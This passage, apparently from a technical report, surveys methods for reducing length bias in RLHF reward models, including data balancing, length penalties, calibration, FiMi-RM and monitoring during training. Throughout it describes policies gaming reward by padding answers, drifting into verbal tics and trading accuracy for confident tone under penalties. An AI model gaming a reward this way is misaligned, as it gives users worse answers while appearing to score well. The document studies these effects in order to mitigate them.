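| Reward model accuracy, balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Within-prompt reward-length correlation, original pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt reward-length correlation, balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| SFT model's average answer (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Policy's average answer, original pairs | 230 | 257 | 94 |
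| Policy's average answer, balanced pairs | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Balanced policy's win rate against the original policy | no result | 57% | 44% |

Balancing worked best on Stack, the dataset of technical questions. The new policy wrote answers 42% shorter than the original policy's, and simulated annotators preferred them. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little apart from length.

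The RLCD reward model still favoured longer answers after balancing. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models rely heavily on a small set of easy examples in which length predicts the winner. Another possible reason is that the losing answers came from prompts asking for unhelpful replies. A reward model could learn to reward signs of helpfulness, such as specific suggestions. A policy's longer answers would usually contain more of these, so reward would still correlate with length even if the model didn't reward length itself.

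Bu and colleagues repeated the method on WebGPT with newer models. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with Llama-3-8B and by 5.7 with Vicuna-13B, compared with the drop of about three points reported earlier for a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. The loss of accuracy also depends on the test data. When they tested the 7-billion-parameter reward model on a different dataset of assistant conversations, balancing cut the reward-length correlation from 0.66 to 0.32, and accuracy barely changed (63.4% and 63.3%).

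### Does balancing remove a real preference?

Bu and colleagues object that balancing can remove a justified link between length and quality along with the bias, because it counts wins regardless of the reason for them.

A simple model makes the objection precise. Suppose that within one bucket

P(longer answer wins) = σ(a + Δq)

where Δq is how much better the longer answer is and a is the annotators' bonus for length alone. The odds that the longer answer wins are e^(a + Δq). Discarding a third of its wins multiplies those odds by 2/3, which has the same effect as subtracting 0.41 from a. The amount is 0.41 whether the original 600 wins came from bias or from quality.

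If the two answers in every pair were equally good, a was 0.41 before balancing, and balancing correctly reduces it to zero. If annotators had no bias and the longer answers were better, a was zero and balancing changes it to −0.41. A reward model that recognised quality perfectly would then prefer the shorter of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Such overcorrection could explain why balancing made the correlations on WebGPT and Stack slightly negative, and why Bu and colleagues' balanced policy averaged 125 tokens when its SFT model averaged 198.

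Balancing does not stop a reward model from learning what makes longer answers better. The data still contain 400 pairs in which the longer answer won, many of them presumably because it included a useful fact or a step that the shorter one left out. The reward model can learn to reward those directly. Balancing keeps it from using length as a substitute, which a policy in training can exploit by adding words without adding facts. The results on Stack support this, because the balanced reward model led to answers that were both shorter and preferred.

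The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the people who labelled the test pairs may share the length bias. Test labels from a different source than the training labels would allow a fairer measurement, and a Chinese dataset provides them.

### CheemsPreference, a Chinese dataset

Wen and colleagues balanced a Chinese dataset called CheemsPreference, which they built alongside CheemsBench. It has 27,861 instructions from real users, each with about five answers from models such as Qwen2.5 and GLM-4. They first used rules to remove abnormally long answers and those with too many non-Chinese symbols. People compared answers to 3,260 of the instructions, and GPT-4o compared answers on the larger set.

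The Chinese prompt included an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, but the answers GPT-4o preferred still averaged 458 characters, against 394 for those it rejected. The averages for the human labels were much closer, at 440 and 433. GPT-4o's larger gap made balancing worth trying, though it doesn't prove a stronger bias, because the people judged only a subset of the instructions.

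The researchers split the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer won, then cut the larger group to the size of the smaller. This amounts to a single bucket of unlimited width, so winning answers could still be longer on average. As a second remedy, they used a reward model trained on the human labels to filter out unreliable GPT-4o labels. The table compares reward models built on Qwen2.5-72B. The first two columns show agreement with the human labels in CheemsBench.

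| Processing of GPT-4o's labels | Open prompts | User instructions | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 74.3% | 82.2% |
| Length balancing | 79.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Filtering with the human-trained model | 83.7% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Both | 83.7% | 82.6% | 91.7% |

Balancing raised accuracy here but lowered it in most of the English tests, probably because GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and people labelled the test pairs, so learning a bias peculiar to GPT-4o did not improve test accuracy. The larger gain on RewardBench is less impressive because that benchmark favours shorter answers.

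Balancing added almost nothing to accuracy once the researchers had filtered the labels. Human supervision apparently corrected most of the errors that balancing would have corrected, and many others. A team that can afford several thousand careful human comparisons should therefore probably collect those first. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much balancing reduced the effect of length on the scores.

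### Synthetic pairs that vary length or content

Developers can also create new pairs that separate length from content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds. For the first, it changed an answer's length but kept its meaning. For the second, it changed the content, for instance by removing a detail or substituting a fact, but kept the length about the same.

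They started with 50,000 English pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and rewrote answers to generate about 945,000 comparisons. A classifier removed the few rewrites that had changed the wrong property. When only the length of an answer changed, a reference reward model reversed its preference for 47% of the original pairs. The final training set of 412,286 examples combined those reversals with the matching pairs of equal length.

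To measure length bias, Kim and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.9% of these cases, and the retrained one did so in 49.3%. Random guessing would give 50%, and the retrained model's average on RewardBench was also close to that, at 50.6%. The retrained model no longer favoured longer answers, but these tests give no evidence that it could identify better ones.

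The policy results are more encouraging. With the retrained reward model, answers became 45% shorter, and the policy's win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. A policy trained with Odin wrote answers of similar length but won only 11.3%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. It is unclear how a reward model with accuracy so close to chance could produce this improvement, and the result needs to be replicated with a stronger model.

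Bharadwaj and colleagues made simpler synthetic pairs by taking pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and rewriting the rejected answer to show it. For length, this pairs a concise preferred answer with a padded rejected one. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. Fine-tuning on the mixture brought the reward models' preference for length closer to people's. But if padded answers are always rejected, a reward model may learn to penalize length itself, as Fein and colleagues suspect happened with several recent models.

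Random pairing avoids this risk. Singhal and colleagues took answers that had lost their original comparisons and marked each as better than an answer to some other prompt. The off-topic answer may be longer or shorter, so only relevance predicts the winner. Adding 25% more data this way cut the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5%. The other two changes to reward model training that they tested lowered accuracy. *RRM* (2024) also augments the training data to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts such as length and format.

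Using any of these methods in Chinese requires a rewriter that can pad and condense Chinese text naturally. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to detect translated or awkward sentences rather than detect padding.

### Balancing within each language and task

A reward model can learn a length bias in one language from a bilingual dataset that looks balanced overall. In this hypothetical example, all the pairs fall in the same length bucket. The longer answer wins slightly more often than it loses in English, and much more often in Chinese. As before, each cell gives wins for the longer answer, then wins for the shorter one.

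| Hypothetical pairs | Original | Balanced together | Balanced separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,200 and 4,800 | 4,495 and 4,800 | 4,800 and 4,800 |
| Chinese | 700 and 300 | 605 and 300 | 300 and 300 |
| Total | 5,900 and 5,100 | 5,100 and 5,100 | 5,100 and 5,100 |

Balancing the languages together and balancing them separately both discard 800 pairs. When the developer balances them together, the longer answer still wins 67% of the Chinese pairs, while the shorter answer wins slightly more than half of the English pairs. A reward model can easily distinguish the languages, so it can learn a bonus for length in Chinese and a small penalty in English. Balancing separately prevents this, but it discards 40% of the Chinese pairs, which are already scarce, so reweighting would be better there. Separate buckets also avoid treating a 50-token difference as equally large in both languages,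 which is wrong under some tokenizers.

Wins for longer and shorter answers may also balance overall but not within each task. If longer travel plans usually win and longer answers to factual questions usually lose, the reward model may learn a different length preference for each. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes giving the reward model different system prompts for different kinds of data, which would make separate preferences especially easy to learn. InternLM2's developers also fixed the total length of each training batch at 16,384 tokens to save computation, but this does not balance wins between longer and shorter answers.

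The objection about real preferences applies again when tasks are balanced separately, since people may have good reason to want longer travel plans. A developer can choose a different target split for each task. If annotators who check facts choose the longer travel plan 55% of the time, the developer could match that share by cutting 600 longer wins to 489 and keeping all 400 shorter ones. Annotators would need to do this extra checking on only a sample from each task and language.

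## Length penalties, token budgets and corrected rewards

A developer can also leave the preference data alone and correct the reward instead. The simplest correction is a length penalty:

r′ = r − λL

Here r is the reward model's score, L is the answer's length and λ is the amount subtracted per token. If every score were quality plus b points per token, as in the simplified formula for length bias, setting λ to b would remove the bias exactly. But b can differ between prompts, languages and ranges of length, and most of the more elaborate methods try to allow for this.

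### One penalty, two prompts

In this invented example, the concise egg answer is better than the padded one, and the full travel plan is better than the bare list of sights.

| Hypothetical answers | Tokens | Score | Score after a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg, concise | 60 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Boiling an egg, padded | 260 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Three days in Beijing, list of sights | 100 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
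| Three days in Beijing, full plan | 500 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The penalty correctly moves the concise egg answer above the padded one, but it also moves the list of sights above the full plan. A penalty reverses a pair when λ exceeds the gap in score divided by the gap in length. That threshold is 0.15 points per 100 tokens for the egg answers and 0.125 for the travel answers, so any λ large enough to correct the egg pair also demotes the full plan.

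The same problem arises between languages. Suppose a reward model adds 0.15 points per 100 tokens in Chinese and 0.05 in English. A shared penalty of 0.10 per 100 tokens leaves a net bonus of 0.05 in Chinese and a net penalty of 0.05 in English. With the spread of lengths and KL coefficient used earlier (s = 80 tokens, β = 0.04), the ideal policy's Chinese answers would grow by 80 tokens on average and its English answers would shrink by 80.

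Counting characters can also distort a length penalty, because padding may be penalized much less in Chinese than in English. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. At the characters-per-token rates of Qwen3.5's tokenizer, this would subtract 0.45 points per 100 tokens of English but only 0.17 per 100 tokens of Chinese.

A length penalty that suits one reward model may not suit another, because their scores have different scales. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank chat models by their answers to AlpacaEval, a set of English instructions. The penalty usually brought the rankings closer to human votes, but it made the ranking from InternLM2-7B worse and had no effect on the one from Eurus-RM-7B.

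### Kimi K2's token budgets

When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, it set a maximum number of tokens per answer for each type of task instead of using a single λ. It cut off and penalized any answer that exceeded this budget. Its main concern was computing cost, because reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer. The extra length can help with complex reasoning but often isn't worth the expense on other tasks.

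A budget of 150 tokens for quick questions and 600 for travel plans would handle both hypothetical pairs, penalizing the padded egg answer but not the full plan. But extra tokens within the budget aren't penalized. A policy that padded the egg answer to 140 tokens would keep any bonus the reward model gives for length, so a biased reward could still push answers up towards the limit. The method also depends on sorting prompts correctly, since a request for one restaurant in Beijing doesn't need the travel-plan budget.

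Kimi K2's training algorithm subtracts the average reward of a prompt's answers from each answer's reward. If every answer exceeds the token budget and receives the same penalty, the subtraction cancels the penalty, so it doesn't train the policy to write shorter answers. Budgets therefore work best when at least some answers already fit within them.

Moonshot claims that the budgets significantly improved token efficiency and encouraged concise, effective answers, but it reports no comparison with a model trained the same way without budgets. It also doesn't disclose the budgets or the size of the penalty. Penalizing long answers very likely shortened them, but the size of the effect is unknown, as is whether it was similar in Chinese and English.

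### Post-hoc calibration

Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that, over a broad mix of prompts, longer answers are no better or worse on average, so any trend in scores with length is bias. They also assume that the bias changes gradually with length and that the dataset contains enough answers of every length. The procedure has five steps:

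1. For each answer, select the third of the dataset closest to it in length.
2. Give each selected answer a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the largest difference in the selection. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores and read off its value at the original answer's length.
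4. Repeat the fit three times with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the line, so that outliers have little influence.
5. Subtract the final value from the original answer's score.

Statisticians call this kind of curve fitting LOWESS. It fits a separate local line for each answer, so the estimated effect of length can be steep among short answers and flat among long ones. The method needs no new labels or training, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

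Applying a length penalty before the calibration increased the average gain on RewardBench from 2.93 points to 3.11. The calibration alone lowered the scores of five of the 33 reward models, by about one point at most. It also reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. The length penalty alone reduced it only to 0.21 and made some models favour short answers.

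Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. They tested two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with two reward models each. Compared with using the original scores, calibrating the scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 7 to 10 percentage points and shortened answers by 15% to 24%. A plain length penalty achieved much of this. In one Llama run, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration.

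### Fitting a curve while training the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into the reward model's training. Its method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model that has learned a length bias. A small neural network then learns to produce values that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Because its only input is the length of each answer, the network can learn only the part of the scores that length predicts.

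The reward model then trains further on a loss with two terms:

pairwise preference loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

Here r̂ is the small network's prediction and ρ is the Pearson correlation across the training batch. The second term pushes the scores away from whatever pattern the network has found. The two models train in turns of eight steps each, so the network can track the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant λ cannot match that shape, because a value large enough for answers under 100 tokens overcorrects longer ones.

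Zhao and colleagues trained and tested reward models on English conversations from Anthropic. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs.

| Accuracy on test pairs | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
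| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM made accuracy much more even and changed overall accuracy by at most a point. As with data balancing, weakening any preference for length would produce some of this shift, so the policy results are better evidence of an improvement. When the reward models labelled pairs for DPO, FiMi-RM cut the Qwen policy's average answer from 254 tokens to 174. The Qwen policy's length-controlled win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the Gemma policy's rose from 57.4% to 59.5%.

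Driving the correlation to zero also assumes that length should not predict quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. The correlation pools answers to different prompts, which can make it misleading, as described earlier. With only 16 pairs in a batch, chance alone can produce a sizeable correlation.

### Response-conditioned modelling

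Cai and colleagues found that their reward models relied little on the prompt. When they replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt", accuracy hardly fell and sometimes rose. One Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.1%. The longer answer was preferred in 59.8% of the pairs, so a model could do about as well by always choosing the longer answer.

Their remedy, which they described in 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 words. The method adds a limit of 200 words to the prompt and teaches the reward model to score the answer lower with that limit than without it. For a rejected answer, it adds a limit that the answer meets and teaches the model to score it higher with the limit. The added loss is

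−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − log σ(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l))

where x₁ is the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ is the prompt with the limit that the rejected answer meets. Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so a general preference for length cannot lower this loss. The model has to relate length to the request.

Both kinds of comparison are necessary. Cai and colleagues observed that a reward model trained with only the first kind can learn to give lower scores whenever a prompt includes a length limit. Removing either kind reduced one Qwen2-1.5B model's accuracy from 71.5% to below 60%.

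GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, once with the rejected answer longer and once with it shorter, so that quality could be measured separately from length.

| Accuracy on the rewritten pairs | Ordinary | Odin | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

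They also trained a small Qwen2 policy with PPO, using each of the three 7-billion-parameter reward models. The response-conditioned reward more than halved the average answer length compared with the ordinary reward. The policy's win rate against its starting model was 49.3%, clearly better than the 40.3% with the ordinary reward, but this doesn't establish that the policy improved on its starting model.

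The method roughly doubles the number of preference pairs, and Cai and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Anyone adapting it to Chinese would have to check that teaching a model to obey length limits also stops it from favouring longer responses when the prompt doesn't mention length.

### Splitting the reward into length and quality

In 2023, a team at Fudan University proposed separating length from quality with a product of experts. Two models learn from the same preference pairs, one specialising in length and the other in quality. Each estimates the probability that an answer wins, and the method multiplies their estimates and rescales them so that the two outcomes add up to one. This is the same as adding the experts' score gaps:

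P(y_w preferred) = σ(Δ_quality + Δ_length)

If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs only because of its length, the length expert can account for this by scoring longer answers 0.41 points higher. Training then no longer pushes the quality expert to learn the bias, so developers can train the policy on the quality expert alone. However, the length expert's score may also include credit for useful detail, because detail and length usually occur together. Cai and colleagues warn that designs with two branches can also make training unstable, and note that the Fudan team trained the two models at different learning rates.

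Bu and colleagues developed this idea into the adaptive method whose results on WebGPT appeared earlier. One shared language model feeds three small output layers, and the reward is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

where q is a quality score, l is a length score and w is a weight that depends only on the prompt. If the longer answer has a length score 0.5 points higher and a quality score 0.2 points lower, a weight of 0.1 makes the shorter answer win by 0.15. A weight of 0.8 makes the longer one win by 0.2.

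The training loss favours a length score that correlates with response length and penalises correlation between the quality score and length. It also pushes the weights of the two layers that produce these scores to be orthogonal, so that the layers use different information from the shared model. The additional layers increase computation by only 0.75%.

Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on WebGPT and tested it on three datasets. They then repeated the training with two other base models.

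| Reward model accuracy | Ordinary | Length balancing | Odin | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-static (assistant conversations) | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The adaptive model beat both other corrections in all five comparisons but was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two. Bu and colleagues also compared each model's reliance on length with that of human ratings in four online forums, including ones on baking and legal advice. The adaptive model followed the human pattern more closely than Odin or the ordinary model did. Four forums are a small sample, and the weight w comes from the same kind of labels that may contain the bias.

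### Calibrated scores that still depend on length

Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the best one. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. The results were different among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N selection compares.

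| Correlation within prompts, before and after calibration | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 |

The correlation within prompts grew stronger for three of the five models on AlpacaEval and four of the five on GSM8K. All four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K.

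This happens in the earlier example of nine answers about leap years, eggs and Beijing, where scores rose with length only across prompts. A straight line fitted to all nine answers rises by 0.30 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line changes the three egg scores from 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 to 1.0, 1.05 and 0.7, apart from a constant, and their correlation with length drops from zero to −0.79. The calibration treats a difference between prompts as a length bias and so penalises longer answers. On GSM8K the opposite may have happened. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve would fall with length and subtracting it would favour longer answers.

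The practical effects were mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with calibrated scores won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons against uncalibrated choices. Two models did significantly worse with calibration and two did significantly better. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the other models' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

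Defenders of calibration can reply that Lamparth and colleagues used it at full strength without tuning. Huang and colleagues multiply the correction by a strength setting, γ. The best value on RewardBench was 1.4, and a developer could choose a value below 1 elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues chose 1 because it is the value that removes the correlation over all answers.

Tuning γ would help in some of these cases. On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models went from a positive correlation to a negative one, so a weaker correction should bring the correlation close to zero. But the AllenAI model already gave shorter answers higher scores, and any positive γ would probably strengthen that tendency. A developer could instead subtract each prompt's average length and score before fitting the curve, to remove differences between prompts. This requires several answers to each prompt, and nobody in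 these studies tested it.

Huang and colleagues trained four DPO policies, and calibration raised the length-controlled win rate of each by 7 to 10 points. These gains are large, and they are stronger evidence than results from a fixed set of scores because they come from trained policies. But a length-controlled win rate is a single measure of quality, so it might miss a new fault that the judge doesn't notice.

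### How suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when correcting one bias leads a policy to exploit another. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model with GRPO, a Skywork reward model and a simple length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Average result | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
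|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence in answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but with the larger penalty, the model was more confident and more often wrong on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to the starting model's, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

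Lamparth and colleagues suggest that length penalties lead to more confident answers by discouraging hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, and earlier research found that reward models score confident answers higher. A policy that drops these phrases avoids some of the length penalty and gets a higher score for confidence.

A formula makes the mechanism clearer. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the SFT model's answers, adding a length penalty changes the ideal policy's average confidence by

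−λ · cov(length, confidence) / β

The covariance is negative if longer answers tend to be less confident, so the penalty raises confidence even though it depends only on length. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens, confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their correlation is −0.25. With λ at 0.1 points per 100 tokens and β at 0.04, average confidence rises by 5 percentage points. Replacing confidence with quality in the formula gives the effect on quality. If the SFT model's longer answers tend to be better, the penalty makes the policy worse.

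The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and the results for the smaller penalty were at or near the threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy with the larger penalty also varied widely between runs. The experiment is good evidence that substitution can happen, but not that most length penalties cause it.

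Accuracy, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are therefore among the features worth checking in the trained policy's answers. A developer can also try several penalty strengths. If a weaker penalty improves the policy, the original was too strong. If no weaker penalty helps, the penalty is probably removing something useful.

### Comparing the methods

Huang, Zhao, Bu, Lamparth and their colleagues tested their methods on English data. Cai and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection of conversations, but report no separate Chinese results and tested their policies on English instructions. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 for both Chinese and English but didn't publish the effect of its token budgets in either language. Later accounts of Fudan's product-of-experts method mention no Chinese results. Several of the experiments used Qwen models, but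 that doesn't show how the corrections work on Chinese text.

For a bilingual reward model, a developer could fit a separate calibration curve for each language. With a shared curve, the developer could mistake a difference in score between Chinese and English for an effect of length. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored answers were enough for a useful fit, so the shortage of Chinese data need not prevent fitting a separate Chinese curve.

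The published results do not rank the methods reliably, because each team used its own data and tests. Zhao et al., Cai et al. and Bu et al. all report better results than Odin, but each team ran Odin itself.

| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Each token adds the same bonus everywhere | A value for λ | Demotes fuller answers; the right λ varies by prompt, language and reward model |
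| Token budget | Each type of task has a sensible maximum | Task labels, budgets and a penalty | Leaves padding below the limit; cuts off answers that need more room |
| Post-hoc calibration | Average quality doesn't depend on length | A few hundred or more scored answers | Treats differences between prompts as length bias |
| FiMi-RM | Quality and length should be uncorrelated | Further training and a small extra network | Removes justified credit for detail; batch correlations are noisy |
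| Response-conditioned modelling | Learning explicit length limits also reduces bias elsewhere | Prompts with added limits and about twice as many pairs | Learns to reward or penalise the limits themselves if one kind of pair is missing |
| Product of experts | One expert can absorb length without absorbing quality | Two models trained together | The length expert takes credit for useful detail |
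| Bu and colleagues' adaptive method | The prompt shows how much length should count | Three output layers and varied preference data | Learns annotators' bias for each type of prompt |

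## Monitoring and updating the reward model during training

Developers usually balance the preference data and correct the reward before policy training begins, then test the result on answers from existing models. During training, the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the tests. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 80% of ordinary pairs, but in only 20% of pairs where the worse answer opens with a long restatement of the question. If such pairs make up 2% of the test set, accuracy is 78.8% and the weakness is easy to miss. The restatement earns extra reward during training, so it spreads. Once such pairs make up 60% of comparisons between the policy's own answers, the reward model gets only 44% of those comparisons right, but its accuracy on the old test set is still 78.8%.

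In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed verbal habits spreading during two training runs. In one, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the second run, on story writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising in both runs, while scores on outside benchmarks rose at first and then fell.

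### MiniMax-M1's length monitoring

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese developer MiniMax's technical report on its reasoning model, describes a reward model that failed during training despite extensive testing. MiniMax used a generative reward model on about 25,000 general prompts that fixed rules could not grade reliably. When the correct answer was known, the reward model graded how well each response agreed with it on a five-level scale. For creative writing and similar tasks, it compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score of −1, 0 or 1.

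Before training, MiniMax checked the reward model against human labels, including blind judgments by several annotators on open-ended tasks. It also used the reward model to pick the best of N answers and compared the result with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is correct. If pass@N is 80% and the chosen answer is correct on 70% of the problems, the reward model picked a wrong answer on 10% of the problems when a correct one was available.

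The reward model still scored longer outputs above concise ones that may have been better, regardless of how good the reasoning was. Writing a critique before scoring therefore doesn't rule out length bias, even though Quark's generative reward model discouraged self-praise. Before training, MiniMax added data with a wide range of lengths, sources and quality levels, included adversarial examples that exposed the weakness, and changed the model's architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning.

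MiniMax then made continuous monitoring its main defence. During training, it checked whether the policy's outputs were getting longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. When they were, the team immediately recalibrated the reward model. The comparison with task success is essential because MiniMax wanted the model to reason for longer on hard problems, and raised the maximum output from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in stages to allow this.

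The report gives no alarm thresholds, no count of how often the team recalibrated, and no lengths or success rates before and after. It also doesn't explain what recalibration involved, which could range from revising the grading prompt to retraining on new pairs. The size of the benefit is unknown because the report doesn't compare the run with an unmonitored one. The finding that remedies applied before training often failed is more persuasive, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, but the report gives no numbers for that either.

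### Shaping, clipping and normalization

MiniMax also used reward shaping, value clipping and normalization to reduce the influence of extreme scores caused by superficial features such as length. Reward shaping adds or adjusts terms in the reward, clipping caps extreme values, and normalization puts values on a common scale. The report gives no formulas for these steps, and the order in which they are applied can matter a great deal.

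Suppose a scorer gives four answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and gives a padded fifth answer 4.8. The padded answer is 3.6 points above the group's average. Capping scores at 1 cuts that lead to 0.56. But MiniMax's training algorithm, like GRPO, divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which the cap also reduces. The padded answer's adjusted reward therefore falls only from 2.00 to 1.95. Capping the adjusted reward, after the division, would limit it more effectively. With either cap, the padded answer still ranks first, so training continues to reinforce it.

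MiniMax's three-value comparisons already prevent such extreme scores on open-ended tasks. A length bias can still turn a tie with the reference answer into a win, and capping the scores does not correct that error.

### A monitoring rule and a false alarm

For example, a developer could set aside 200 prompts of each type, record the length and success rate of the SFT model's answers, and repeat the measurement on the model being trained every 50 steps. An alarm would go off if average length was more than 15% above the SFT model's and the success rate had risen by less than two percentage points. For mathematics, success means a correct result. For other prompts, people judge whether the answer meets the request, without knowing which model wrote it.

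| Hypothetical check at step 200 | Average length (tokens) | Success rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, Chinese | 300 → 420 | 71% → 71% | Yes |
| Everyday questions, English | 300 → 320 | 72% → 74% | No |
| Travel plans, Chinese | 600 → 750 | 60% → 72% | No |
| Hard mathematics | 4,000 → 5,600 | 20% → 21% | Yes |

To investigate the first alarm, an editor cuts the apparent padding from the new Chinese answers, and annotators compare the short and long versions. They rate most pairs as ties, so the added text was not helping. The developer recalibrates the reward model with pairs in which the short version wins or ties.

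The mathematics alarm was false. With one attempt per problem, the policy solved 42 problems instead of 40, but chance could easily move the difference by four percentage points. When the developer ran 16 attempts per problem, the success rate had risen from 20% to 25%. The policy was solving more problems with its longer reasoning, and a length penalty could have reversed the gain. The alarm was also doubtful because an answer checker graded the mathematics, so a length bias in the reward model could not have directly rewarded the longer solutions.

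Comparing each check with the SFT model also catches slow drift. If answers grew by 5% between checks, a rule that compared each check only with the previous one would never be triggered, even though answers would be 48% longer after eight checks. Models with several reasoning settings need a separate baseline for each. DeepSeek, for instance, trained the three levels of reasoning effort in *DeepSeek-V4* with different length penalties.

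Recalibration is also the wrong response when outputs grow longer for another reason. MiniMax extended its output length to 80,000 tokens in stages, and late in each stage the ends of some outputs became garbled. Unsuccessful outputs were growing much faster than successful ones, and the team traced the problem to how its training loss weighted them. It changed the loss, limited the size of updates and stopped repetitive outputs early. A separate rule ended any output in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was stuck in a loop.

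Moonshot's reward exempts hard problems from its length limit. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes Toggle, which alternates between training with and without a token budget. In the budget phase, answers over the budget get no reward, but only on problems where the policy's average accuracy exceeds a threshold. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers at the start of training.

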